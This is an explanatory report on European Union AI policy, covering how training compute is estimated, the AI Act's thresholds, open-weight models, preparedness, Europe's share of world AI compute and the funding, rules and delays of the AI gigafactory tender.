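# Compute, open-weight model safety and preparedness in European Union AI policy

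## What the EU is trying to do, and the terms it uses

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 countries that make much of their economic law together. Since early 2025 its executive body, the European Commission, has put forward a series of laws, funding schemes and plans on artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission wants more computing power for AI inside Europe ("compute"), wider use of AI models that developers publish openly ("open-weight models"), and readiness for the harm or disruption that very capable AI could cause ("preparedness").

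Policymakers connect these concerns because they affect the same models at different stages. Who can train a model depends on access to compute, and who can use and modify it afterwards depends on whether its weights are open. Preparedness determines what happens when dangerous capabilities spread or a foreign supplier withdraws access.

The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), a yearly review of digital policy, traces the urgency to 2025, when Russia's war against Ukraine, efforts to rely less on China and renewed tension with the United States exposed Europe's dependence on outsiders for chips, cloud services and AI. In the same year, AI agents became able to find software vulnerabilities and carry out cyber operations. The public seems to share the concern. In a Commission survey, 82% of EU citizens said the EU should depend less on digital technology from outside,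 though fewer (58%) would switch to a European provider even if it cost slightly more.

Sovereignty is the common term in these texts. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines it broadly as Europe's ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies while reducing strategic dependencies and resisting foreign interference. The Commission added that it does not mean isolation or a break with foreign suppliers. Much of the policy relies on a narrower sense, the ability to use and control a technology without a foreign government or company being able to cut it off. An American or Chinese model that a European firm has downloaded onto its own machines largely meets the narrow definition but does little to meet the broad one. Nobody abroad can switch the model off, but Europe did not develop it and may be unable to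 build its successor.

### Compute and how to count it

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. Computers run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired result, and adjust the weights slightly. They repeat this a vast number of times. Developers may then test the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. Inference means using the finished model. When a user sends a question, computers run it through the weights to produce an answer.

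Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) calls it fundamental at every stage, from training to deployment. The distinction between stages matters for policy because training is a large cost that the developer pays before release, while the cost of inference, or running the model, grows with the number of users. A country that downloads somebody else's model avoids the cost of training but still needs chips and electricity for inference, so open models reduce the need for domestic compute without removing it.

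The EU provides public compute mainly through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys and runs supercomputers with member states. An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputing site with support services for AI developers. An AI gigafactory is a planned, much larger, privately led site from which EuroHPC and member states will buy computing time. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines gigafactories in law and requires them to have enough capacity both to develop very large models and to run inference on a large scale.

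People measure compute in several units. Investors and grid operators tend to use megawatts of data-centre power, while procurement officials tend to count chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel. Regulators count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This differs from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second.

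Nobody counts the operations one by one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers may choose their own method of estimation, and the annex sets out two standard ones. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reaches in practice. The Commission's worked example is an image-generating model with 1 billion parameters, whose developer reported 200,000 GPU-hours of training. That could mean 1,000 chips running for 200 hours (720,000 seconds). If each chip has a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and runs at 50% utilisation, training takes 1,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 × 720,000, or about 10²³ FLOP.

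The same arithmetic shows why the number of chips decides who can train the largest models. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 1,000 chips in the example would need a little over two years to do that much computation, while 25,000 of the same chips at the same utilisation would need about a month.

The other method starts from the model, and needs no knowledge of the hardware:

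training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that developers split text into. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. Another model in the annex has only 600 million parameters but used more compute, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

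This second formula is an approximation for "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, so putting their total parameter count into the formula gives too high an estimate. The Commission allows an error of up to 30% in either direction.

The European Commission asks developers of the largest models to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples by machine and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for safety tests, or for failed experiments that only taught the engineers something, does not count. Developers may also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model when they use distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This last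 exclusion seems significant because a distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability while its developer reports a modest compute figure.

The Commission uses training compute as a first test of whether a model is a general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many products. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but uses it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at ten times that figure, because it performs a single task.

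Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems available or under development at a given time. The term has no fixed numerical threshold, and a model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Once training ends, the developer decides who gets the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can monitor that use, update the model, raise the price or end the service.

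An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A hospital, ministry or start-up can run a copy on its own machines, without sending data to the developer, and fine-tune it for its own purposes. But outsiders cannot tell from the weights how the developer trained the model. A fully open-source model, in the stricter sense many researchers prefer, also comes with the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it, so that outsiders can study how the model was made and in principle rebuild it.

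The AI Act's own test of openness lies somewhere between these. The model must have a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its weights and information on its architecture and use must be public. The developer does not have to publish the training data, and the European Commission acknowledges that such a release may include little information about that data. A model described as "open source" in an EU legal text may therefore be less open than a computer scientist expects. A model fails the test if its licence allows only research use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, even if the company calls it "open" and the weights are free to download.

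The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, responded to the April 2025 action plan with *Back to the future*, which presents open models as a route to independence. The paper argues that they lower the cost of entry for smaller European firms and reduce the power of a few corporate gatekeepers. It calls on the EU to reserve a substantial part of its AI factories and gigafactories for training such models and to host them free of charge. In support, it cites a figure that businesses would have to spend 3.5 times more on software without open source. That figure covers software in general, so it is weak evidence about AI models, which cost far more to train and run than most programs cost to copy.

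A developer that discovers a dangerous use of a closed model can block that use, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission counted open models among the tools that can already strengthen Europe's cyber defences. It also expected advanced capabilities to become more accessible to everyone, including criminals, as open models catch up with the frontier.

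### What preparedness covers

Preparedness is the capacity to foresee, test for, withstand and respond to harms and disruptions from advanced AI. In EU policy, this includes losing access to AI as well as its misuse. For example, attackers might use a frontier model to find security flaws in a bank's software, or the bank might lose access to the frontier model it was using to find those flaws itself.

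That second possibility has become more concrete with structured access, in which a provider gives a risky model only to selected users under set conditions. The European Commission accepts that safety can justify such limits, but objects that the criteria are often opaque and the decisions often made outside the EU, so European authorities and operators of critical infrastructure may wait for tools they need. It also wants contingency measures in case a provider or a non-EU government restricts or withdraws access. Compute is also part of preparedness, since the Commission reported that EuroHPC's access rules would include provisions for emergencies and crises.

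The term "systemic risk" has different meanings in two EU texts. In the AI Act, it means large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause across the EU. In the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation on data centres, cloud sovereignty and AI projects, it refers to Europe's dependence on critical digital infrastructure. As the memorandum notes, the AI Act does not cover sovereignty.

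The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Providers can show they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that sets out specific measures.

### Who decides, and what binds

Most EU laws begin with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend it and must agree on a final text. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a summary of the proposed act of that name, confirms that this ordinary legislative procedure applies, with Parliament and the Council deciding as equals. The proposal is not binding until both approve a text, and the final law may differ considerably from the Commission's version.

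EuroHPC is an exception because its legal basis is the treaty articles on joint research bodies, which let the Council adopt the rules after consulting Parliament. The Council used this procedure to add gigafactories to EuroHPC's mandate in January 2026.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state once adopted. The legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules on AI, while regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. Changing such rules takes another law, such as the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act to simplify its implementation.

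A communication, strategy or action plan announces what the Commission intends to fund, organise or propose, and creates no legal duties for companies or governments. According to the law firm Revera's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*, the cybersecurity plan adds no obligations and concerns the application of existing laws. Guidelines are also non-binding, but companies ignore them at some risk because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act.

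Member states largely control several things that determine whether these policies work. They choose their own energy mix and are responsible for their own national security, while local and national authorities grant most building permits. The Commission can set a target for data-centre capacity, but it does not control the grid connections and land needed to meet it. ECFR pointed out in its response to the 2025 plan that authorities had halted new data-centre construction in Dublin until 2028.

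As of December 2026 the main instruments have the following status:

- AI Act (13 June 2024): binding regulation, in force since 1 August 2024 and amended in July 2026.
- AI Continent Action Plan (9 April 2025): Commission communication, not binding.
- Apply AI Strategy (October 2025): Commission communication on the adoption of AI in industry and public services, not binding.
- Amended EuroHPC regulation (16 January 2026): binding Council regulation, in force since 20 January 2026.
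- Tech Sovereignty Package (3 June 2026): two proposed regulations, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, with a non-binding open-source strategy and energy roadmap.
- Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI (7 July 2026): Commission communication, not binding.

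## How much AI compute Europe has

Most estimates put Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5%, against roughly three quarters for the United States. However, several of these estimates rely on the same kind of data, and they differ on whether "Europe" includes the UK and Norway. They also count machines by location, which reveals little about who owns or can use them.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

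*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts the EU's share of AI compute at nearly 5%, compared with about 75% for the United States and 14% for China. The report, written for the research institute RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman et al., 2025). *AI data centres in Europe*, the Centre's submission to the European Commission, also gives 5%, but this figure seems to come from the same research, so it adds no independent support.

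Pilz and colleagues counted the AI supercomputers operating in March 2025. To compare different chips, they measured each machine in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform as well. They found 50,000 H100-equivalents in the EU, 110,000 in China and 850,000 in the United States. The EU figure excludes the UK and Norway. Working together at 50% utilisation, the EU machines could have reached the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days, and the American machines in about six hours.

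The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the true totals to be 5–10 times higher, which for the EU would mean 250,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. The percentages are accurate only if the missing machines are distributed across countries like the recorded ones. Negele and colleagues note that the data cover government supercomputers more fully than private ones. This may overstate the EU's share, since EuroHPC runs large public machines there.

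In a newer estimate based on customs records and data on domestic chip production, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, so Europe's share is at most about 18%.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, lists known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW in Europe, including the UK and Norway. It projects that Europe will have around 2 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. It assumes that Europe's current global share is roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025.

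Their own figures could also give a lower share. They put world capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, growing around 2.2-fold a year, which would give 66 GW by the end of the year. Europe's 2 GW would be only 3% of that. However, the list may miss some sites and some AI chips in general-purpose data centres. An earlier draft of Europe 2031 noted that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, left only about 2% for all countries outside the United States and China. That is hard to reconcile with the 18% in Epoch AI's customs data.

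About 5% is therefore a reasonable working figure, but an error of two percentage points either way would not be surprising.

### The Snabe blueprint

By the end of 2026, two US data-centre sites with a combined 2.4 GW will have more AI computing capacity than the whole of Europe, according to a comparison by Jim Hagemann Snabe reported by HuffPost Greece. Snabe is the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI and has chaired the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen received his blueprint for industrial AI on 30 November 2026.

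HuffPost Greece did not define "Europe", although the blueprint's count of AI models includes the UK. The claim is plausible even if the UK and Norway are included, given that Europe 2031 forecasts 2 GW for that wider area.

Snabe proposed raising Europe's share of world AI compute from under 5% to 15% by 2030. He put the current American share at 78% and the Chinese share at 11%. These figures are very close to the 77.6% and 10.8% in Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which charts Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters through 2025. The blueprint's baseline figures therefore probably come from data on known clusters, as the 2025 estimate does, and may have the same gaps.

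A group that included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already called for the same target of 15% by 2030 in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*). The EU has adopted neither proposal. Snabe's blueprint is advisory, and a public consultation runs until 22 January 2027, according to Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. Von der Leyen has promised to take stock in March 2027.

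The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into Snabe's appointment after non-governmental organisations complained about possible conflicts of interest, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*. Snabe has suspended several roles while he serves as envoy, including a seat on Google Cloud's advisory board.

### Located, owned and rented compute

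A target of 15% "for Europe" could refer to compute located in Europe, compute that Europeans own, or compute that European developers can rent. An American company's data centre in Germany adds to the compute located in Europe but not to what Europeans own. It adds to what European developers can rent if the company rents its chips to anyone, but not if it reserves them all for its own models.

The 5% refers to where the compute is located. Europeans probably own a smaller share, because American companies run many of the largest sites on the continent. The Journal's *The real climate and water footprint of Europe's 800 planned data centres* covers 76 "hyperscale" projects, the very large sites typical of the biggest cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta operate half of them. Epoch AI estimated that those four and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter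 of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Companies can build advanced models without owning the chips. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. European companies can also rent chips from American clouds, in Europe or elsewhere. Epoch AI now tracks chip use separately from chip ownership, starting with five of the largest developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

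The European Commission reported in its memorandum on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act that EU providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the market. These figures are suppliers' shares of the whole cloud market, including ordinary storage and business software, so they do not measure AI compute. The market was also growing fast, so EU providers could lose half their share without shrinking.

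The figures are better evidence of dependence. The Commission fears that access could be cut off from abroad and that foreign laws may compel the large providers to hand over data. Negele and colleagues accept that renting from foreign clouds is an immediate and effective solution, but they see drawbacks. Renting strengthens the providers that already dominate and leaves European customers exposed when capacity runs short and the provider decides whom to serve first. Distant data centres are also too slow for some uses, such as controlling robots or vehicles, where milliseconds matter. An American-owned data centre near the user would avoid the delay but would still be under foreign control.

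### Why Europe has so little

The Journal and its partners counted about 800 planned data centres across 32 countries in Europe, but thought companies were unlikely to complete them all.

Approval alone takes about 48 months on average, according to Negele and colleagues. At that pace, a company that applied in December 2026 would get its permit in December 2030, at the end of the period Snabe's target allows. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would shorten these procedures for some projects.

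A large AI site can draw as much power as a major industrial plant, and even a project with a permit can wait years for a connection where the local grid is full, as ADZ's *Der Hunger der Maschinen* describes. Europe's data centres have long clustered around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, which together have about 3.8 GW in operation. Developers are now building farther from these hubs in search of land and power. The large campuses planned for 2026–2028 are on average 175 km from the main hubs, compared with 46 km for those finished in 2022–2025. Europe's grids remain largely national, with bottlenecks at the borders.

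Grid delays cannot explain the whole gap with the United States, because American developers face them too. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that grid constraints are delaying projects in both places and that developers are responding by planning their own gas-fired power plants. Such plants are less attractive in Europe, where industrial gas cost 345% more than in the United States in 2023, according to Negele and colleagues.

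Industrial electricity in the EU cost 158% more than in the United States that year. Prices vary widely within Europe, and builders seem to respond to the differences. Europe 2031 finds that most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic countries, which have abundant hydropower, and projects that France, with its nuclear plants, will hold 37% by 2031.

AI funding is also scarcer in Europe. In the first half of 2024, investors put more than $35 billion into AI start-ups worldwide, of which EU-based companies received around 6%. Pension funds, which can wait years for a return, are small in most of Europe. Their assets in the EU equalled about 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States and 100% in the UK. The cost of training the largest models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Negele and colleagues, who collected these figures, add that large American cloud companies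 announced almost €300 billion of investment in AI data centres in 2025.

The remaining cause is weak local demand, though the type of customer matters. In 2024, 13.5% of EU firms reported using AI. An American survey in April 2025 found that about 8% of firms had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The survey questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results don't suggest a gap in everyday use large enough to explain why the United States has about 15 times as much compute.

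Europe's scarcity of large AI developers explains more. The think tank interface found in a policy brief on gigafactories that frontier laboratories drive AI data centre construction in the United States. A laboratory can sign up in advance for most of a site's capacity, which gives the builder a predictable income. Europe has too few such laboratories to fill many sites of that size.

These causes reinforce one another. Developers that cannot find compute or capital at home may leave, which leaves fewer customers to justify building more compute. It is therefore hard to tell from the 5% figure alone whether Europe's lack of compute is a cause or a result of its having few frontier developers.

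### What the targets require

Raising Europe's share from 5% to 15% takes much more than tripling its capacity, because the rest of the world keeps building. To triple its share in four years, Europe needs an annual growth factor about 32% higher than the world's (3^(1/4) ≈ 1.316).

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Europe 2031 projects that growth in total global AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031 as chip production reaches its limits. Its earlier draft cites a forecast of 300 GW by 2030, which would mean average growth of about 1.78-fold a year from 30 GW in early 2026.

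The Commission's main target, set out in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. That requires growth of 17–25% a year, which looks modest compared with the rates above. If Europe's AI compute grew by 25% a year, its share would change as follows.

| World growth per year | Growth Europe needs to reach 15% in four years | Europe's share after four years if it grows 25% a year |
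|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 1.65-fold | 5% |
| 1.78-fold | 2.34-fold | 1.2% |
| 2.2-fold | 2.90-fold | 0.5% |

The last column is too pessimistic as a forecast because the Commission's target covers all data centres. AI accounts for only a small part of the EU's data centre capacity, and that part can grow much faster than the total. A study for the Commission put the total at 12.4 GW in 2025, according to ADZ, while the European network of grid operators counted 9.9 GW using a different definition.

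If the EU tripled its capacity from 12.4 GW to about 37 GW by 2031, it would meet the Commission's target in full. If it also devoted all of the added capacity to AI, which is a generous assumption, it would have roughly 27 GW for AI, including what already exists. That is about 7% of the 370 GW that Europe 2031 expects worldwide, and less than half of the share that Snabe wants. If half of the new capacity went to other uses, the share would fall below 5%.

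These sums use power as a rough measure of compute, since the compute per gigawatt depends on the chips. According to Europe 2031, China has about 11.5% of world AI compute measured in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips are less efficient. Chips also improve quickly. Epoch AI reports that shipments of one line of AI chips from the American company Broadcom rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. Better chips will give Europe more compute per gigawatt, but they will not raise its share of world compute, since American buyers get them too.

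Snabe's blueprint puts the 15% at 36 GW of data centre power, according to HuffPost Greece. This implies a world total of 240 GW in 2030. If the world reaches 300 GW, 36 GW would be only 12%. The 36 GW would also exceed the roughly 28 GW that the Commission expects for all EU data centres by 2030, according to Enlit's summary of the Commission's energy roadmap. If all 36 GW is for AI, Europe's AI capacity, now about 2 GW, would have to slightly more than double every year for four years. Approval takes 48 months on average, so this seems unachievable unless most of the sites already have permits or governments change the procedures very soon.

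### How much compute is enough

A share of world compute is an odd measure of need, because a continent could leave much of a 15% share idle or find 5% sufficient. Europe 2031 justifies 15% as a step towards Europe's share of the world economy, about 25%. It also argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a substantial part of the world's compute. But in its ambitious scenario, part of the growth comes from American AI companies that invest in Europe, and Europeans would not own those companies' data centres. European governments would have legal authority over the sites, but it is unclear how much bargaining power that would give them.

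How much compute Europe needs depends on what the compute is for. Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster for a limited time, and the cluster can be built wherever power is cheap. Whether Europe needs many such clusters depends on whether it will have developers to use them. In its brief on gigafactories, also published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, interface criticises the Commission for seeming to assume that a lack of compute is the main reason Europe lags in AI. It proposes that sites either secure one or a few very large customers or serve many clients with smaller needs. According to Mediafax, Snabe told the Financial Times that the EU should invest in specialised industrial models and not compete with American and Chinese frontier models at any cost. If Europe followed that advice, most of his 15% would have to be used for inference.

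Many experts are less willing to give up on frontier training. The AI Office consulted more than 100 of them in 2026. According to the European Commission's summary, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), they consider weaker models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones. They called compute, and the energy to power it, the most urgent priorities for the next two years.

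The case for inference capacity depends less on whether Europe produces a leading developer, since running imported models also requires it. The Centre for Future Generations cites a McKinsey estimate that European demand for data centres of all kinds will rise from about 10 GW in 2024 to 35 GW. Such forecasts assume that businesses will adopt AI widely, and supporters of an adoption-first strategy would fund adoption before building more capacity.

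For security needs, control over compute matters more than volume. A defence ministry may need machines that no foreign company can switch off, but it does not need a large share of the world's chips. The Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the critical public contracts that would require European control were "not a very big part of our services", according to The National (2026).

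Building too much compute is expensive. Most of the cost of a data centre is fixed once the chips are in place, so a cluster that is busy 40% of the time costs about two and a half times as much per useful hour as one that is always busy. The owner cannot store unused hours until demand arrives, and newer chips steadily reduce what the old ones can earn. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025) raises the possibility that publicly funded sites will become "cathedrals in the desert", impressive buildings with little around them. Households could also end up paying for new power lines and power plants, which is why Snabe proposed that data-centre operators bear the extra cost to the energy system.

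Some spare capacity may still be worth paying for. If a foreign supplier withdrew its service, Europe would need machines to run a replacement, and it could not build them in a few weeks. The size of this reserve should depend on which services must keep running, rather than on a percentage of world compute.

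## AI factories and gigafactories: how public money buys compute

The EU and its member states buy and run the supercomputers at AI factories themselves. For the much larger gigafactories, none of which exists yet, they plan to buy compute from private consortia that would raise the money and build the sites.

### The 19 AI factories

EuroHPC is setting up 19 AI factories, along with 13 "antennas", smaller centres that help users elsewhere access the supercomputers. In its press release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC lists 12 supercomputers already in place and promises start-ups and smaller companies free, tailored support.

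Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for computing time through EuroHPC's access calls. Under the rules of the Council of the European Union, most use must go to publicly funded research, public-sector applications and innovation by smaller companies, except on a class of "industrial-grade" machines. A large company that wants to run a commercial service will usually have to get its computing time elsewhere. Member states hold their own share of the time and can give some of it to EuroHPC, mainly for start-ups and smaller firms.

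The strongest AI factory is JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts its capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. A single developer using all of JUPITER at 40% utilisation would reach the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days, but in practice many users share the machine. The Council concluded that even the most advanced factories could develop "mainly middle-range AI models", and gave this as a reason for building larger facilities.

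### How a consortium wins a contract

The Council's regulation of January 2026 sets the scale of a gigafactory at three to four times the number of advanced processors in the strongest AI factory. The tender EuroHPC opened on 30 July 2026 implements this with two sizes of project, medium ("Lot 1") and large ("Lot 2"). Each project grows in two phases.

| | Medium site (Lot 1) | Large site (Lot 2) |
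|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum capacity, phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum capacity, phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum power for computing, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| National money | at least as much as the EU | at least as much as the EU |

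These minimums measure total performance rather than the number of chips. Evaluators multiply the number of chips by a score based on technical specifications, with the H100 at 1 and Nvidia's newer Rubin chip at 7.27. About 13,800 Rubin chips would therefore meet the requirement for a large site. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that each site would house at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips, which considerably overstates the minimum.

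EuroHPC will consider a company's bid only if the host country has sent a formal letter committing its share of the money. Eighteen member states, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, have signed the joint purchasing agreement with EuroHPC, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). The nine missing from its list are Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia.

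Companies then form a consortium or, as EuroHPC JU prefers, a new joint company. Its members need a combined average annual turnover above €200 million, and experience of building and running at least one data centre of 5 MW or more in the past three years. That is a low requirement for a project that must eventually reach 120 or 150 MW.

Independent experts and financial institutions help EuroHPC assess the bids. Bids can earn up to 100 points in the final ranking: 25 for the price of computing time, 20 for technical quality, 20 for financial feasibility, 12.5 for the number of chips, 12.5 for the quality of the services and 10 for the benefit to Europe. EuroHPC then offers contracts to the highest-ranked bidders, who have up to 18 months to open the site.

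The regulation lets the EU either pay for part of the machines and own that part, or commit to buying computing time. The tender uses the purchase option. Payments start only when the site opens and run for five years, so the consortium still has to finance construction, but it can show lenders a guaranteed customer. The drawback is that the public ends up with no equipment. Under the ownership option, a consortium that took over the EU's machines would have had to convert their remaining value into further computing time.

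For large sites, 60% of the time public buyers get in the first contract is for expert access to the hardware and for managed platforms on which developers train, adapt and run models. The other 40% is for ready-to-use AI services, which suit public administrations and small companies. For medium sites the split is 50/50. Public bodies, smaller companies' innovation projects and EU-funded industrial research will get the EU's share free, and EuroHPC may also give free time to open frontier projects.

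The consortium sells the rest commercially. Its customers may include the American cloud giants, or "hyperscalers".

### Rules on ownership and suppliers

The strictest ownership rule applies to the coordinator, the company that leads the consortium. It must have its legal seat in the EU, and EU entities or citizens must control it. The company hosting the site must be established in a member state, and the machines must be located in the EU. Other partners may come from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that includes the United States, or from countries with certain EU partnership agreements.

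The published tender's control test seems looser than what the Commission first described. *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026* (Orru, 2025) reported the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that foreign companies could take part if Europeans owned a majority of the consortium and no "high-risk suppliers" were involved. OpenAI had already expressed interest in joining consortia. Because the test applies to the coordinator, which can be one shareholder among several, a foreign partner could perhaps hold a larger stake than Virkkunen suggested.

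Other rules limit what foreign partners can do after they join. Staff of the coordinator or host must run the core systems from within the EU, and the consortium may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies in non-EU countries. A public governance body of the Commission and the states that pay must approve any change of ultimate ownership, any move of critical assets out of the EU and any significant change in the site's purpose.

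The tender makes a large exception for "anchor customers", which rent much of a site's capacity and may resell it. They can run their part themselves, and the tender's rules on sovereignty and on keeping data in the EU do not cover the services they sell. An American cloud company could therefore serve its usual customers from a publicly supported European site, largely on its own terms.

The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, had asked EuroHPC in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) to exclude consortia in which non-European hyperscalers hold a dominant position and to reserve capacity for Europeans. The control test for coordinators meets part of the first request, but the exception for anchor customers goes against the second.

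Consortia may buy chips from Europe or from "like-minded" countries. To make supply easier, the Commission followed up the EU–US trade deal by signing letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. A letter of intent normally sets out a plan rather than a binding order, and these would probably not protect a consortium if Washington restricted exports.

### What is promised and what is firm

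In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for up to five gigafactories. It now expects €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money for up to seven. The Czech outlet Lupa.cz describes this as halving the public investment from €20 billion. Public investment per site has fallen from €4 billion to about €1.4 billion.

The €10 billion consists of up to €5 billion from the EU and at least as much from member states. Of the EU's share, only €1 billion is available under the current budget, which ends in 2027. With matching national money, about €2 billion is firm, or 7% of the €30 billion headline figure.

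The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which member states and Parliament are still negotiating. It also depends on a successor to EuroHPC being in place to spend it, and on the consortia meeting their contractual targets. If the money never comes, a medium site could stay at 25,000 H100-equivalents, barely more than JUPITER has now, unless its owners pay for the expansion themselves.

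The maximum amounts may be hard to reach, because the regulation caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on that infrastructure, whereas EuroHPC roughly estimates that an entire gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion. A consortium that installed only the minimum of 13,800 Rubin chips would have to spend over €400,000 per chip to qualify for the full sum. That seems implausible, so it would have to install many more chips or accept less funding.

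If the EU pays its maximum of 17%, national contributions must also be at least 17%, so the public share comes to 34% of the computing infrastructure. Industry experts complain that this is a much smaller share of the real cost, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays a report by the Reporter portal. They are right that the consortium must pay for buildings, electricity and staff. Their claim that the 34% covers only AI chips is more doubtful, because the tender refers to the "overall computing infrastructure".

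### The delays

The timetable has slipped repeatedly:

- **2025:** An informal call for interest draws 77 proposals for 60 locations. The Commission had expected four or five. At one point it hoped to choose the sites by the end of the year.
- **December 2025:** Virkkunen says the formal call will open in January or February 2026 instead of December, because officials are still working on the legal framework.
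- **30 July 2026:** EuroHPC opens the tender, with bids due on 12 November.
- **22 October 2026:** Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports an extension to 3 December. EuroHPC had not received any bids.
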